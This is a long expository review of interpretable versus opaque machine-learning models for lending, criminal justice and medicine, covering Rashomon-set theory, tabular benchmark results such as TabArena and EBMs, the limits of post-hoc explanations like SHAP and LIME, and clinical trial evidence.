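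Other algorithms find collections of good GAMs and scoring systems. For neural networks, researchers have to rely on samples. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several ways to get them, such as training a network repeatedly from different random starting points or altering its final layer. The results depend on the method. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), varying the starting weights often gave the widest spread of accuracy, so fewer networks came close to the best one than when only the order of the training data varied. On easy image datasets, every sampled network was close enough to the best one to count as good, even at a small tolerance. These experiments show that many good neural networks exist, but they are evidence for an interpretable alternative only if some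 interpretable model is close to those networks.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggest that regulators should look at the whole set of near-optimal models, since organisations produce many of them during development anyway. If someone finds a way to fool the model in use, the organisation can switch to another good one. But each model it discloses reveals more about the people in the training data. In their experiments on COMPAS data, more varied collections of trees gave better protection against attacks but leaked more information. A regulator could inspect these models in confidence, but publishing them might expose defendants' records.

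### What the theory can and cannot justify

A proof that a good interpretable model exists doesn't produce one. Finding even one optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Some versions of the proof also have conditions that nobody can fully check, because they refer to a model's error on all future cases. Under a rule that deployers must justify opacity, the theory could support a presumption that searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile, but the opaque model would still have to be compared with an actual interpretable one.

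The deployer's search method also matters. Rudin objects to using 1984 decision trees as the comparison, and a finding she and her colleagues report supports her. CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data. Critics can make the opposite mistake if they take a list of trees from TreeFARMS as proof that an interpretable model can match the black box. Those trees perform nearly as well as the best small tree, but the best small tree may perform much worse than the best black box, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

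"Simple" also means something different in the theorems than it does to a judge or a loan applicant. Semenova and colleagues call a class of models simpler if it is smaller or less flexible by a mathematical measure. One of their examples is the class of neural networks with one layer, which most people would find just as baffling as larger ones. By Rudin's stricter definition, a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Anyone using the packing argument to support a law about interpretability has to show that models of this kind lie close enough to the complex ones.

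The argument from noise also fails for some problems. If a complicated function fixes every outcome exactly, the Rashomon set can be tiny, as in the lending example without noise, where it contained a single classifier. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in image recognition and language, where the right answer is usually not random. Simple models sometimes work even when there is little noise, since almost any method can tell handwritten digits apart. But a hospital can't assume that an equally accurate interpretable model exists for its scans, even if one exists for its tables of patient records.

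### Can simplicity be unfair?

Even if a simple model is accurate enough overall, it may be worse for disadvantaged people. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Membership has no effect on how qualified someone is, but fewer disadvantaged applicants have the features that go with high qualifications. A simple score ignores some features and gives all applicants who differ only in those features their average score.

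They measure efficiency by the average qualification of those admitted, and equity by the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove that if a simple score puts people with different qualifications into the same cell, some more complex score is at least as good on both measures whatever proportion the decision-maker admits, and better on both for some proportions.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose that, among applicants with the same grades, 60 percent of the advantaged group and 20 percent of the disadvantaged group wrote strong essays. Without the essays, they all get the same score. If the college ranked the disadvantaged applicants with strong essays higher, it could admit better-qualified students and a larger number of disadvantaged students. Ignoring the essays also gives the college a reason to discriminate, because an admissions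 officer who can't see an essay can use the applicant's group to guess how good it was. The group would tell the officer nothing more if they had read the essay.

This objection is serious for very short rules but weaker for interpretable models in general. The better score may have only one more cell than the simple one, and so be almost as easy to read. The definition of simplicity covers short trees and scores that drop inputs, but a GAM that uses every input need not lump people together in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that simplification is only one route to interpretability. Their decision-maker also starts from the true qualification of every applicant, whereas a real lender has to learn from noisy records. Rudin and colleagues agree that simplifying an already fixed function usually reduces accuracy, but they don't expect this when people learn a model from noisy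 data. A comparison between an opaque and an interpretable model should still report results for disadvantaged groups separately, since equal accuracy overall could hide the loss that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe.

### When good models disagree

Equally good models can make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In the lending example at 60 percent, 8 of the 37 good classifiers disagree with the other 29 about any given cell. Two classifiers chosen at random disagree about roughly a third of applicants. At 70 percent they disagree about a fifth, and without noise there is only one good classifier, so there is no disagreement. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real datasets, disagreement tended to rise in most of them.

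The noise that allows an equally accurate interpretable model to exist also makes the choice of model partly arbitrary. A refused applicant might have got the loan if the lender had picked another, equally good model. An interpretable model lets the applicant see which rule the lender chose and argue for another, but it doesn't make the choice less arbitrary, because there may be many interpretable models to choose from.

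Good models can also reach their predictions in different ways. In credit data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled the values of an external risk estimate to see how much each model relied on it. The error measure rose by 18 percent for boosted trees but by only 1 percent for an interpretable model with similar accuracy. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) cites a study of autonomous driving in which models that performed alike gave very different explanations for the same predictions. An explanation of one model's output may therefore reveal nothing about the world that explanations of other good models would support.

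One remedy is to average many good models, so that less depends on an accidental choice of model. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which averaging largely eliminated the unfairness on standard fairness benchmarks. But an average of several hundred trees is too complicated to follow, so a deployer could justify an opaque model by saying its decisions are less arbitrary. Alternatively, the deployer could use one readable model, run the other good ones in the background, and send a case to a person whenever they disagree, which in the lending example at 60 percent would mean sending every case.

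## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tabular data?

Researchers have directly compared interpretable and opaque models for years, at first on one or two well-known datasets and later on hundreds. Interpretable models have come very close to the best opaque ones on credit files, but they fall far behind on some other tables. Opaque models have also improved quickly since 2025.

### Home-equity loans and COMPAS

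In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released anonymised files on thousands of people with home-equity lines of credit, which are secured on a house. It invited researchers to build a black box that predicted who would fall behind on payments, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable two-layer additive model, which sorts related entries into groups, calculates a risk score for each group and combines the scores in a weighted sum. A loan officer can see which group raised an applicant's risk and then look at the entries in that group.

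The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, someone who fell behind) above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The two-layer model reached 0.806 and boosted trees reached 0.789.

Rudin's other main case is the Broward County rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS produced and which is about as accurate as COMPAS.

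These results are good evidence that accuracy doesn't require opacity, but neither shows how much accuracy a more complex model could add. COMPAS is a weak benchmark for that because its formula is probably a short weighted sum. The tie suggests that courts gain no accuracy from the formula's secrecy, but a large network might still beat both models. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned from the county's own records. The boosted trees in the FICO case were a real black box, but their performance depends on how carefully they are tuned, and advocates of the interpretable model ran the comparison.

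### Comparing many models on many datasets

Later studies rely heavily on GAMs, which add up a separate curve for each input. A prominent modern example, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve from many small trees and can also include effects of pairs of inputs, such as age combined with income.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compares seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM), which are interpretable, with seven standard machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. It reports 68,500 runs, covering many settings for each model, and concludes that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The results show that an interpretable model need not be less accurate, but 20 datasets are too few to establish how often a deployer would lose accuracy by using one, or how much.

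*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 where the model predicts a number and 79 where it answers a yes/no question. It counts 16 methods, nine for numbers and seven for yes/no questions, with four on both lists. These include linear formulas, decision trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

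Billa and colleagues' findings help in choosing a comparator, the interpretable model against which to judge an opaque one. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression did best, and a dataset's characteristics could be used to forecast which method would win. For yes/no questions, they found no stable ranking, and the same characteristics did not help predict the winner. Whether someone will repay a loan or be arrested again is a yes/no question, so a deployer who tries only one interpretable method and finds it worse than the black box has shown little, because another might have done better on the same data.

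Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for very short models take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Because many interpretable methods can't handle missing entries, the researchers deleted incomplete rows and columns and dropped any dataset that would have lost too much data, so their data were tidier than most real files.

### An EBM against opaque models

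In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including EBMs, linear models, boosted trees and several neural networks. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting others for reasons that included duplication, artificial data, tables made from images, and inputs that gave away the answer. They tried about 200 settings for most models, and also combined versions of the same model with different settings into a weighted average, or ensemble. In total they trained about 25 million models.

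They rank the models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Two models compete on each dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. The difference between their ratings gives the share of contests that model A should win against model B:

1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues fixed the scale by giving 1000 points to a random forest with default settings, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

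The best single model was RealMLP, a neural network, with 1569 points. The EBM had 1292 and linear models had 919. With a lead of 277 points, RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83 percent of datasets (1/(1 + 10^(−277/400)) ≈ 0.83). By the same formula, the EBM should beat a linear model on about 90 percent.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's:

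(model's error − lowest error) / model's error.

For yes/no questions, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has 0.82, their errors are 0.20 and 0.18. The best model's error is 10 percent lower, so the EBM's improvability is 10 percent. Averaged over the 51 datasets, improvability was 6.4 percent for RealMLP, 14.4 percent for the EBM and 30.6 percent for linear models.

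Improvability can make a small difference look large. On a survey of airline passengers' satisfaction, the EBM had an AUC of 0.986 and the best model 0.995. That is an improvability of about 64 percent, although both models rank nearly every pair of passengers correctly. The measure also compares each model with whichever of 44 combinations of model and settings happened to do best on the test data. No deployer can expect to meet that standard, because a deployer has to choose beforehand, and even RealMLP came first on only one dataset.

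The EBM's 1292 points belong to an ensemble, which may be harder to read than a single EBM. People can average several curves into one, but ensembles for yes/no questions usually average probabilities, and the result no longer splits exactly into separate effects. With only one choice of settings, the EBM scored 1236, while the best opaque model under the same restriction, a boosted-tree model called CatBoost, scored 1475. At those scores, CatBoost should beat the EBM about 80 percent of the time, which is nearly the same gap as with ensembles.

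Many organisations don't tune their models this thoroughly. With default settings, the EBM had 1202 points and LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, had 1206. The default EBM typically took under five seconds to train per thousand rows, whereas tuning and combining RealMLP took almost two hours. A deployer can hardly object that building an EBM as a comparator would take too long, even if searching for a very short model takes longer.

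### The size of the gap depends on the task

Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table gives AUCs from Erickson and colleagues' results for some yes/no questions. The linear models and EBMs are tuned ensembles, and the last column gives the highest AUC of any single model in any setting.

| Task | Rows | Linear | EBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (FICO) | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
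| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Repayment trouble (Give Me Some Credit) | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Onset of diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Software defects | 10,885 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| Use of a coupon offered to a driver | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Amazon employees' access requests | 32,769 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

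On FICO's data, the EBM correctly orders 799 of every 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower (an AUC of 0.799), and the best model orders 801. This supports the claim that an interpretable model can match a black box on this data, but not that it is better, since well-tuned boosted trees also reach 0.799. The two-layer model's 0.806 doesn't show that interpretable models are better either, because it comes from a separate test. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often used different versions of a dataset under the same name, which often made comparing scores between them invalid.

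In predicting the onset of diabetes, no other tuned ensemble beat the EBM. The score of 0.844 came from an early tabular foundation model with its default settings. Scores on this small dataset typically varied by more than 0.02 from one split of the data to another, so a lead of 0.004 may be luck. The EBM also had the lowest error of any single model in predicting health-care expenses.

Some gaps are much larger. On a dataset of measurements of the sound that wing sections make in an air stream, the EBM's typical error was 1.94 and the best model's was 1.07, about 44 percent lower. Linear models had an error of 4.74.

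EBMs can also be less accurate than the best model on medical data. On 1,014 records of pregnant women at three levels of risk, the EBM had a log loss (an error measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions most) of 0.557, against 0.405 for the best model. For complications after a heart attack, the figures were much closer, at 0.445 and 0.430. A hospital therefore can't infer from one medical dataset how an EBM will do on another.

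None of TabArena's 51 datasets is about reoffending, so the benchmark supports the case for interpretable models more directly in lending than in criminal justice, where the evidence still comes from smaller studies.

### Does noise explain the pattern?

Noise in the outcomes favours simple models, so the EBM should lose little accuracy where even the best model predicts poorly, and more where the inputs almost determine the outcome. Several results fit this pattern. The EBM nearly matches the best model on repayment and hospital readmission, which are hard to predict, but does badly at predicting the sound of a wing section, which follows from physical laws.

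Other results don't fit this pattern. Judging by the best AUCs, software defects are harder to predict than repayment in FICO's data, yet the EBM falls short of the best model by 0.040 on defects and only 0.002 on repayment. It also falls well short on coupons and access requests, which no model predicts perfectly. On a dataset for detecting malicious Android apps, the best model has an AUC of 0.987 and the EBM 0.985, so there is little noise and hardly any gap.

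A low AUC is also weak evidence that outcomes are random given the inputs, because there may be a pattern that no model has found yet. On the software data, boosted trees reached about 0.75, and someone who had tried only those might have concluded that the remaining error was due to chance. TabICL, an early tabular foundation model, later reached 0.776.

How the inputs combine probably matters too. An EBM adds up effects of single inputs and pairs, so it can't represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs at once. For example, the sound of a wing section depends jointly on frequency, air speed, angle and shape. The problem with access requests is different, because a linear model beats the EBM there without using any combinations. All the inputs in that dataset are codes, such as the number of a job role, and the EBM may handle long lists of codes badly.

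So a regulator can't tell from a task's difficulty how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose. Someone has to compare interpretable and opaque models on the deployer's own data and decide whether the gap in accuracy matters.

### Tabular foundation models

The strongest opaque models for tables are now tabular foundation models, large neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. They can predict on a new table without the usual training. For example, a bank would give the network its past loans and their outcomes, together with a new application. The network would process them all at once and return a prediction without changing its parameters.

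*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) introduced a model of this kind in September 2026. The model has 220 million parameters, accepts up to a million rows, and ranked first on TabArena when it came out. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the full leaderboard from October 2026, when two newer entrants, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, ranked above TabPFN-3.5. The table compares some of the October results with TabArena's original ones.

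| Model | Elo, 2025 | Improvability, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | not included | not included | 1957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | not included | not included | 1859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% | 1476 | 15.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM ranks 58th of 99 entries, although many entries repeat a model with different settings. It ranks 53rd on classification and 70th on predicting numbers. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points, which implies that it would beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets. In 2025, the best single model would have beaten the EBM on 83 percent.

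These Elo scores can only be compared within one leaderboard, even if another leaderboard gives the same random forest 1000 points. Linear models gained 69 points between the two leaderboards only because the pool of models had changed, and they fell further behind the best model on each dataset. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, gives 1000 points to a default version of boosted trees instead. A foundation model called TabFM has 1781 points on TabArena and 1274 on BeyondArena, but this doesn't mean it is worse at BeyondArena's tasks. If a law expressed its margin in Elo points, the result of a comparison could change whenever someone added a model to the leaderboard.

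Improvability is easier to interpret, but it also depends on which models are compared. The EBM's improvability rose from 14.4 to 20.6 percent largely because stronger models were added. A comparison from 2025 may therefore understate how much accuracy a deployer would now give up.

The averages don't show whether the gap has widened for credit in particular. The 2025 tests included early foundation models, which gained little on credit data. The best reached 0.801 on FICO's data and 0.788 on credit-card default. But they did much better than the EBM on software defects and maternal health. If their successors follow the same pattern, lenders will gain less from them than the leaderboard suggests.

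Some of these models may also do worse on noisy data because of how developers train them. Cheng and colleagues train theirs on artificial tables, discarding those whose outcomes are too hard to predict from the inputs. They acknowledge that their model may therefore do worse on real data where the inputs only weakly predict the outcome, as is often the case with repayment and reoffending.

Deployers also need predictions about future cases, whereas TabArena tests models on rows chosen at random from the same table as the training data. A lender learns from past applicants and predicts for later ones, and a hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients. BeyondArena includes tests like these, with data divided by time or by group. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on both kinds of test and on very large tables, though TabPFN-3.5's disadvantage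 on the time and group tests disappeared when Prior Labs excluded the largest tables. Cheng and colleagues' results for BeyondArena cover 41 methods, none of them an EBM. The only plainly interpretable ones are linear models, whose improvability is 29.0 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the best entry. It is an open question how much accuracy an EBM would lose under these more realistic conditions.

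### Interpretable versions of foundation models

A tabular foundation model is even harder to inspect than an ordinary black box. A bank that trains boosted trees at least has a fixed set of trees fitted to its own loans. With TabPFN-3.5, each prediction depends on millions of general-purpose parameters and on all the past loans the bank supplies with the application.

One way around this is to let a foundation model write an interpretable one. In *GAMformer* (2024), Mueller, Siems and colleagues trained a network on artificial tables to take a new table and produce the curves of a GAM in a single pass. The user can then make predictions from the curves alone, so the network's complexity no longer matters to the person affected. In their tests, GAMformer did about as well as other leading GAMs. It doesn't close the gap to the best opaque models, because the GAM it produces still has to add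 up separate effects.

A developer could also train an EBM to imitate a foundation model's predictions, then use the EBM to make the decisions rather than as a post-hoc explanation. This might help where the foundation model has learned a pattern that an EBM would not have learned from a small table, but only if an EBM can express that pattern.

Similar cases might also help explain a model's predictions. Cheng and colleagues cite research that found that different tabular foundation models predict in a fairly simple way, by looking for similar examples. In principle, a bank could show a refused applicant the past loans that counted most, but the applicant couldn't follow how the network measured similarity. The nearest-neighbour method is easier to follow because it measures similarity directly from the entries in the file. Billa and colleagues include it among their interpretable methods,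 but it came last on TabArena, with an improvability of 45.3 percent even after tuning. The foundation models' accuracy seems to come largely from the way they measure similarity, which people can't read.

### Repairing the data

Advocates of interpretability can object that these benchmarks leave out its main practical benefit. Every model gets the same finished table, and nobody uses the result to find and fix faults in the data. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City gained more from such fixes than from changing the algorithm. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models without any work on the inputs, which could improve performance and change the ranking.

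A fault can even raise a model's score on a fixed benchmark. Suppose a lender's files have a field for "account manager", and the lender assigns a manager only after a borrower has missed payments. A model trained on old files will rely heavily on this field and do very well on test rows from the same files, but it will fail on new applicants because none of them has a manager yet. In an EBM, the field would stand out as an implausibly large effect, and an analyst would probably remove it. The repaired model would score worse on the benchmark but make better predictions for new applicants.

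TabArena's curators tried to remove tables with faults like this, which makes their results more reliable but also means that the results don't reflect the EBM's usefulness in exposing such faults. On a deployer's raw data, the gap could therefore be smaller than they measured, or even reversed.

The objection has limits, because repairing the data can help opaque models as much as interpretable ones. A team can find the suspicious field with an EBM, delete it, and then train a foundation model on the repaired table. None of the large comparisons measures how often people find faults by reading a model, or how much accuracy they gain by fixing them, so a deployer can't just add an allowance to the interpretable model's score. The deployer could instead let one team work with each type of model on the raw data and test both results on later cases.

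### Can people read an EBM?

Sceptics can also object that an EBM isn't always simple enough to count as interpretable. An EBM with 23 inputs has 23 curves, which a patient analyst can study. If it also uses 50 of the 253 possible pairs of inputs, the analyst has to read 50 two-dimensional charts as well, and the same input may appear in several. One TabArena table, about the biological effects of molecules, has more than 1,700 columns. An EBM for that table still adds up separate effects, but there are too many for anyone to keep in mind.

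The number of charts matters less to a person who wants to contest one decision. Each curve and each pair contributes one number to a loan applicant's score, and the lender can list the largest. An applicant scored on 23 inputs might learn that recent missed payments added most to her risk and the age of her oldest account reduced it most. She could check those entries and ask the lender to recalculate her score. She would find it harder to argue that the rule for an input is unreasonable if that input also affects her score through six pairs.

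A law could limit the number of pairs or require the deployer to report how accuracy changes with each pair it adds. An EBM without pairs is easier to read but may lose some of the accuracy that makes EBMs competitive. Whoever proposes a comparator should therefore show the version that people would have to read, rather than cite the accuracy of the most elaborate EBM and the readability of the simplest one as if they described the same model.

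TabArena doesn't include the short models that Rudin recommends most strongly for courts, such as rule lists, point scores and single small decision trees. Its linear models are simple in form but do much worse than EBMs on average. On credit-card default, their AUC is 0.043 below the best model's, while the EBM's is 0.004 below. Billa and colleagues did test small trees, but only against other interpretable methods. A court that wants a score it can work out on a single sheet of paper therefore can't assume that the score will be as accurate as an EBM, even on data where the EBM matches the black box.

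## Can explanations after the fact or good test results replace interpretability?

On some tabular datasets, an opaque model is clearly more accurate than the interpretable models that researchers have tried. A deployer who wants that accuracy can instead offer a post-hoc explanation of each decision, or test results showing that the model works. If either could fully replace an interpretable model, the deployer would hardly need to justify opacity.

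### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent. Its model starts at 20 percent, adds 65 percentage points if the applicant has been bankrupt, is behind on a debt, or both, and adds 5 points for a short credit history. Ana has all three problems, so her score is 90 percent and the lender refuses her. Anyone could understand this model by reading it, but suppose the formula is secret, so outsiders can only enter applicants' files and see the scores.

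A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the opaque one around a single case. LIME, the best-known method for building one, runs many altered copies of Ana's file through the opaque model. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The result depends on how quickly that weight falls with distance from the original. If only copies with a single change count, the formula assigns points only to her short credit history, because removing just the bankruptcy or just the debt leaves her score at 90. If all combinations count equally, it assigns 32.5 points each to the bankruptcy and the debt, and 5 to the history.

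A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. SHAP, the most popular method, starts in this case with a reference applicant who has none of Ana's problems and scores 20. It adds her problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each one adds. The bankruptcy adds 65 points when it comes before the debt and nothing when it comes after, so it gets 32.5. The debt also gets 32.5 and the history gets 5, for a total of 70, the difference between Ana's score and the reference applicant's.

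A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision. For example, Ana would have got the loan if she had had neither the bankruptcy nor the debt, because her score would have been 25.

Each of these accounts is correct about something, but the SHAP values could easily mislead Ana. She might expect her score to fall to 57.5 if she paid off the debt, when it would stay at 90. She would have known this from the model's own rule, which is that either problem is enough for a refusal.

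### Rudin's fidelity argument

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and the deployer could use it instead. An explanation method that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and someone who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

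Even an explanation that always gives the same output as the model may rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, an explanation such as "high risk because he is black" could match the predictions well and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them.

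Explanations can also leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for explanations that cover a single case. A counterfactual can be true without describing the whole model, and anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the applicant's file with the stated changes. A deployer can also check whether a surrogate's output matches the model's for a particular applicant. But the COMPAS example still applies, because a surrogate can produce the same output as the model for different reasons.

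### When explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

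Newer methods have not removed the problem. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, found that no method was best under all conditions. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation risk getting plausible but inaccurate explanations.

A related problem is that equally good models can have different explanations, but more data helps. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, applied SHAP to several well-performing models on each of five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. The explanations varied widely when the models had learned from fewer than 128 cases, and gradually converged as the number grew. Because the study used only SHAP, it doesn't show that different explanation methods would also converge.

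Researchers have also designed tests to identify the more faithful of two explanations, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these tests can conflict too. The sufficiency test keeps only the facts that the explanation names, and rates the explanation highly if the score hardly falls. The comprehensiveness test removes those facts, and rates the explanation highly if the score falls a lot. The table applies both tests to two possible explanations of Ana's refusal.

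| Explanation | Fall in score if only this fact remains | Fall in score without this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 5 points | 0 points |
| Short credit history | 65 points | 5 points |

The bankruptcy is the better explanation by the sufficiency test, but the credit history is better by the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader. A law that required "faithful" explanations without specifying a test would therefore let a lender choose one that its explanations pass.

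### The deployer's choice of explanation

Conflicts between explanations matter less when everyone wants the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, such as a company and doctors improving a diagnostic tool together, with adversarial ones, such as a bank and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. Conflicting explanations can give the company and doctors more to investigate, but they let the bank pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

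The bank can choose from many explanations for the same decision. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's predicted income, they got four clearly different explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of black box had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Without lying or tampering with the method, the bank could tell an applicant to earn more and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the decision. It could also change LIME's settings, as in Ana's case, or the reference group from which SHAP starts.

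An examiner may learn little about a classifier from its explanations alone. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data with the correct labels, reaching 96 percent accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers who want to give deployers no discretion would have to forbid black boxes. Regulators could reduce discretion by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group in advance. That would stop a bank from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the prescribed method could still mislead people, as SHAP misled Ana.

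There is also a mathematical limit on what attributions can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. The paper proves that for moderately flexible classes of model, including neural networks, these methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They may do better in a given case, but users can't assume so.

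Rerunning the model with changed inputs can work better. If Ana wants to know whether paying off her debt would help, the lender can delete the debt from her file and recalculate her score. A law could give applicants the right to try such changes even when the model is opaque. They would get reliable answers about the changes they tried, though they would have to think of the right ones.

### How much of a model do explanations convey?

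The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP and LIME, they averaged each input's attributions across people with similar values of that input, which gave one curve per input. They then added up the curves to predict new cases, adjusting only the overall level.

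| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The spline model is the interpretable alternative because it is a GAM with smooth curves. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP keeps about 95 percent of the opaque models' advantage over guessing and is almost as accurate as the GAM. Selbæk and Hammer think this counts against Rudin's position, because a deployer can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what people could have learned from an interpretable model.

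AUC, however, measures how well the rebuilt predictor ranks the real outcomes, not how closely it copies the black box. The GAM did slightly better without using the black box at all. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictors with the black boxes' own outputs, the curves from SHAP accounted for 80 percent of the variation and those from LIME for 54 percent, so even the better explanation left a fifth of the variation unaccounted for.

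Explanations that add together a separate curve for each input can't show how inputs combine, such as the rule that either of Ana's problems is enough for a refusal. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent of one another, explaining a complex model this way loses the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place. So a lender might justify an opaque model by the extra accuracy it gets from combinations of inputs, and then give applicants explanations that leave those combinations out.

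Averaging the attributions for hundreds of people can produce an accurate curve even if many of the individual attributions are misleading. This is a problem for a refused applicant, because she gets only her own attribution.

The AUCs come from eight datasets with yes/no outcomes, including spam, wine quality and diabetes, but none about lending or crime. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a standard credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, making it useless for comparing curves. Their GAM also lacked the interactions between pairs of variables that an EBM can include, so the gap of 0.017 may overstate how much performance an interpretable model loses. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover whether people can contest a decision.

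Their experiments do help auditors. They deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures of quality rated the intact version higher. Three did so more than 95 percent of the time on average. Two others, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, usually rated the damaged version higher. A regulator could use the better measures to reject bad explanations, even if nobody can prove which of the remaining explanations is best.

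### The case for relying on tests

A deployer could rely on evidence that the model works instead of explanations. The case for this is strongest in medicine, where doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Drug regulators don't require a known mechanism.

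Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because in theory this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Defenders of opaque medical models conclude that when people understand a disease poorly, they should trust careful tests more than explanations. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients may be misdiagnosed. The defenders would limit each model to the task researchers have tested it on, and would want trials that compare it with existing care.

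A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening meets that standard. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists examine the images, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

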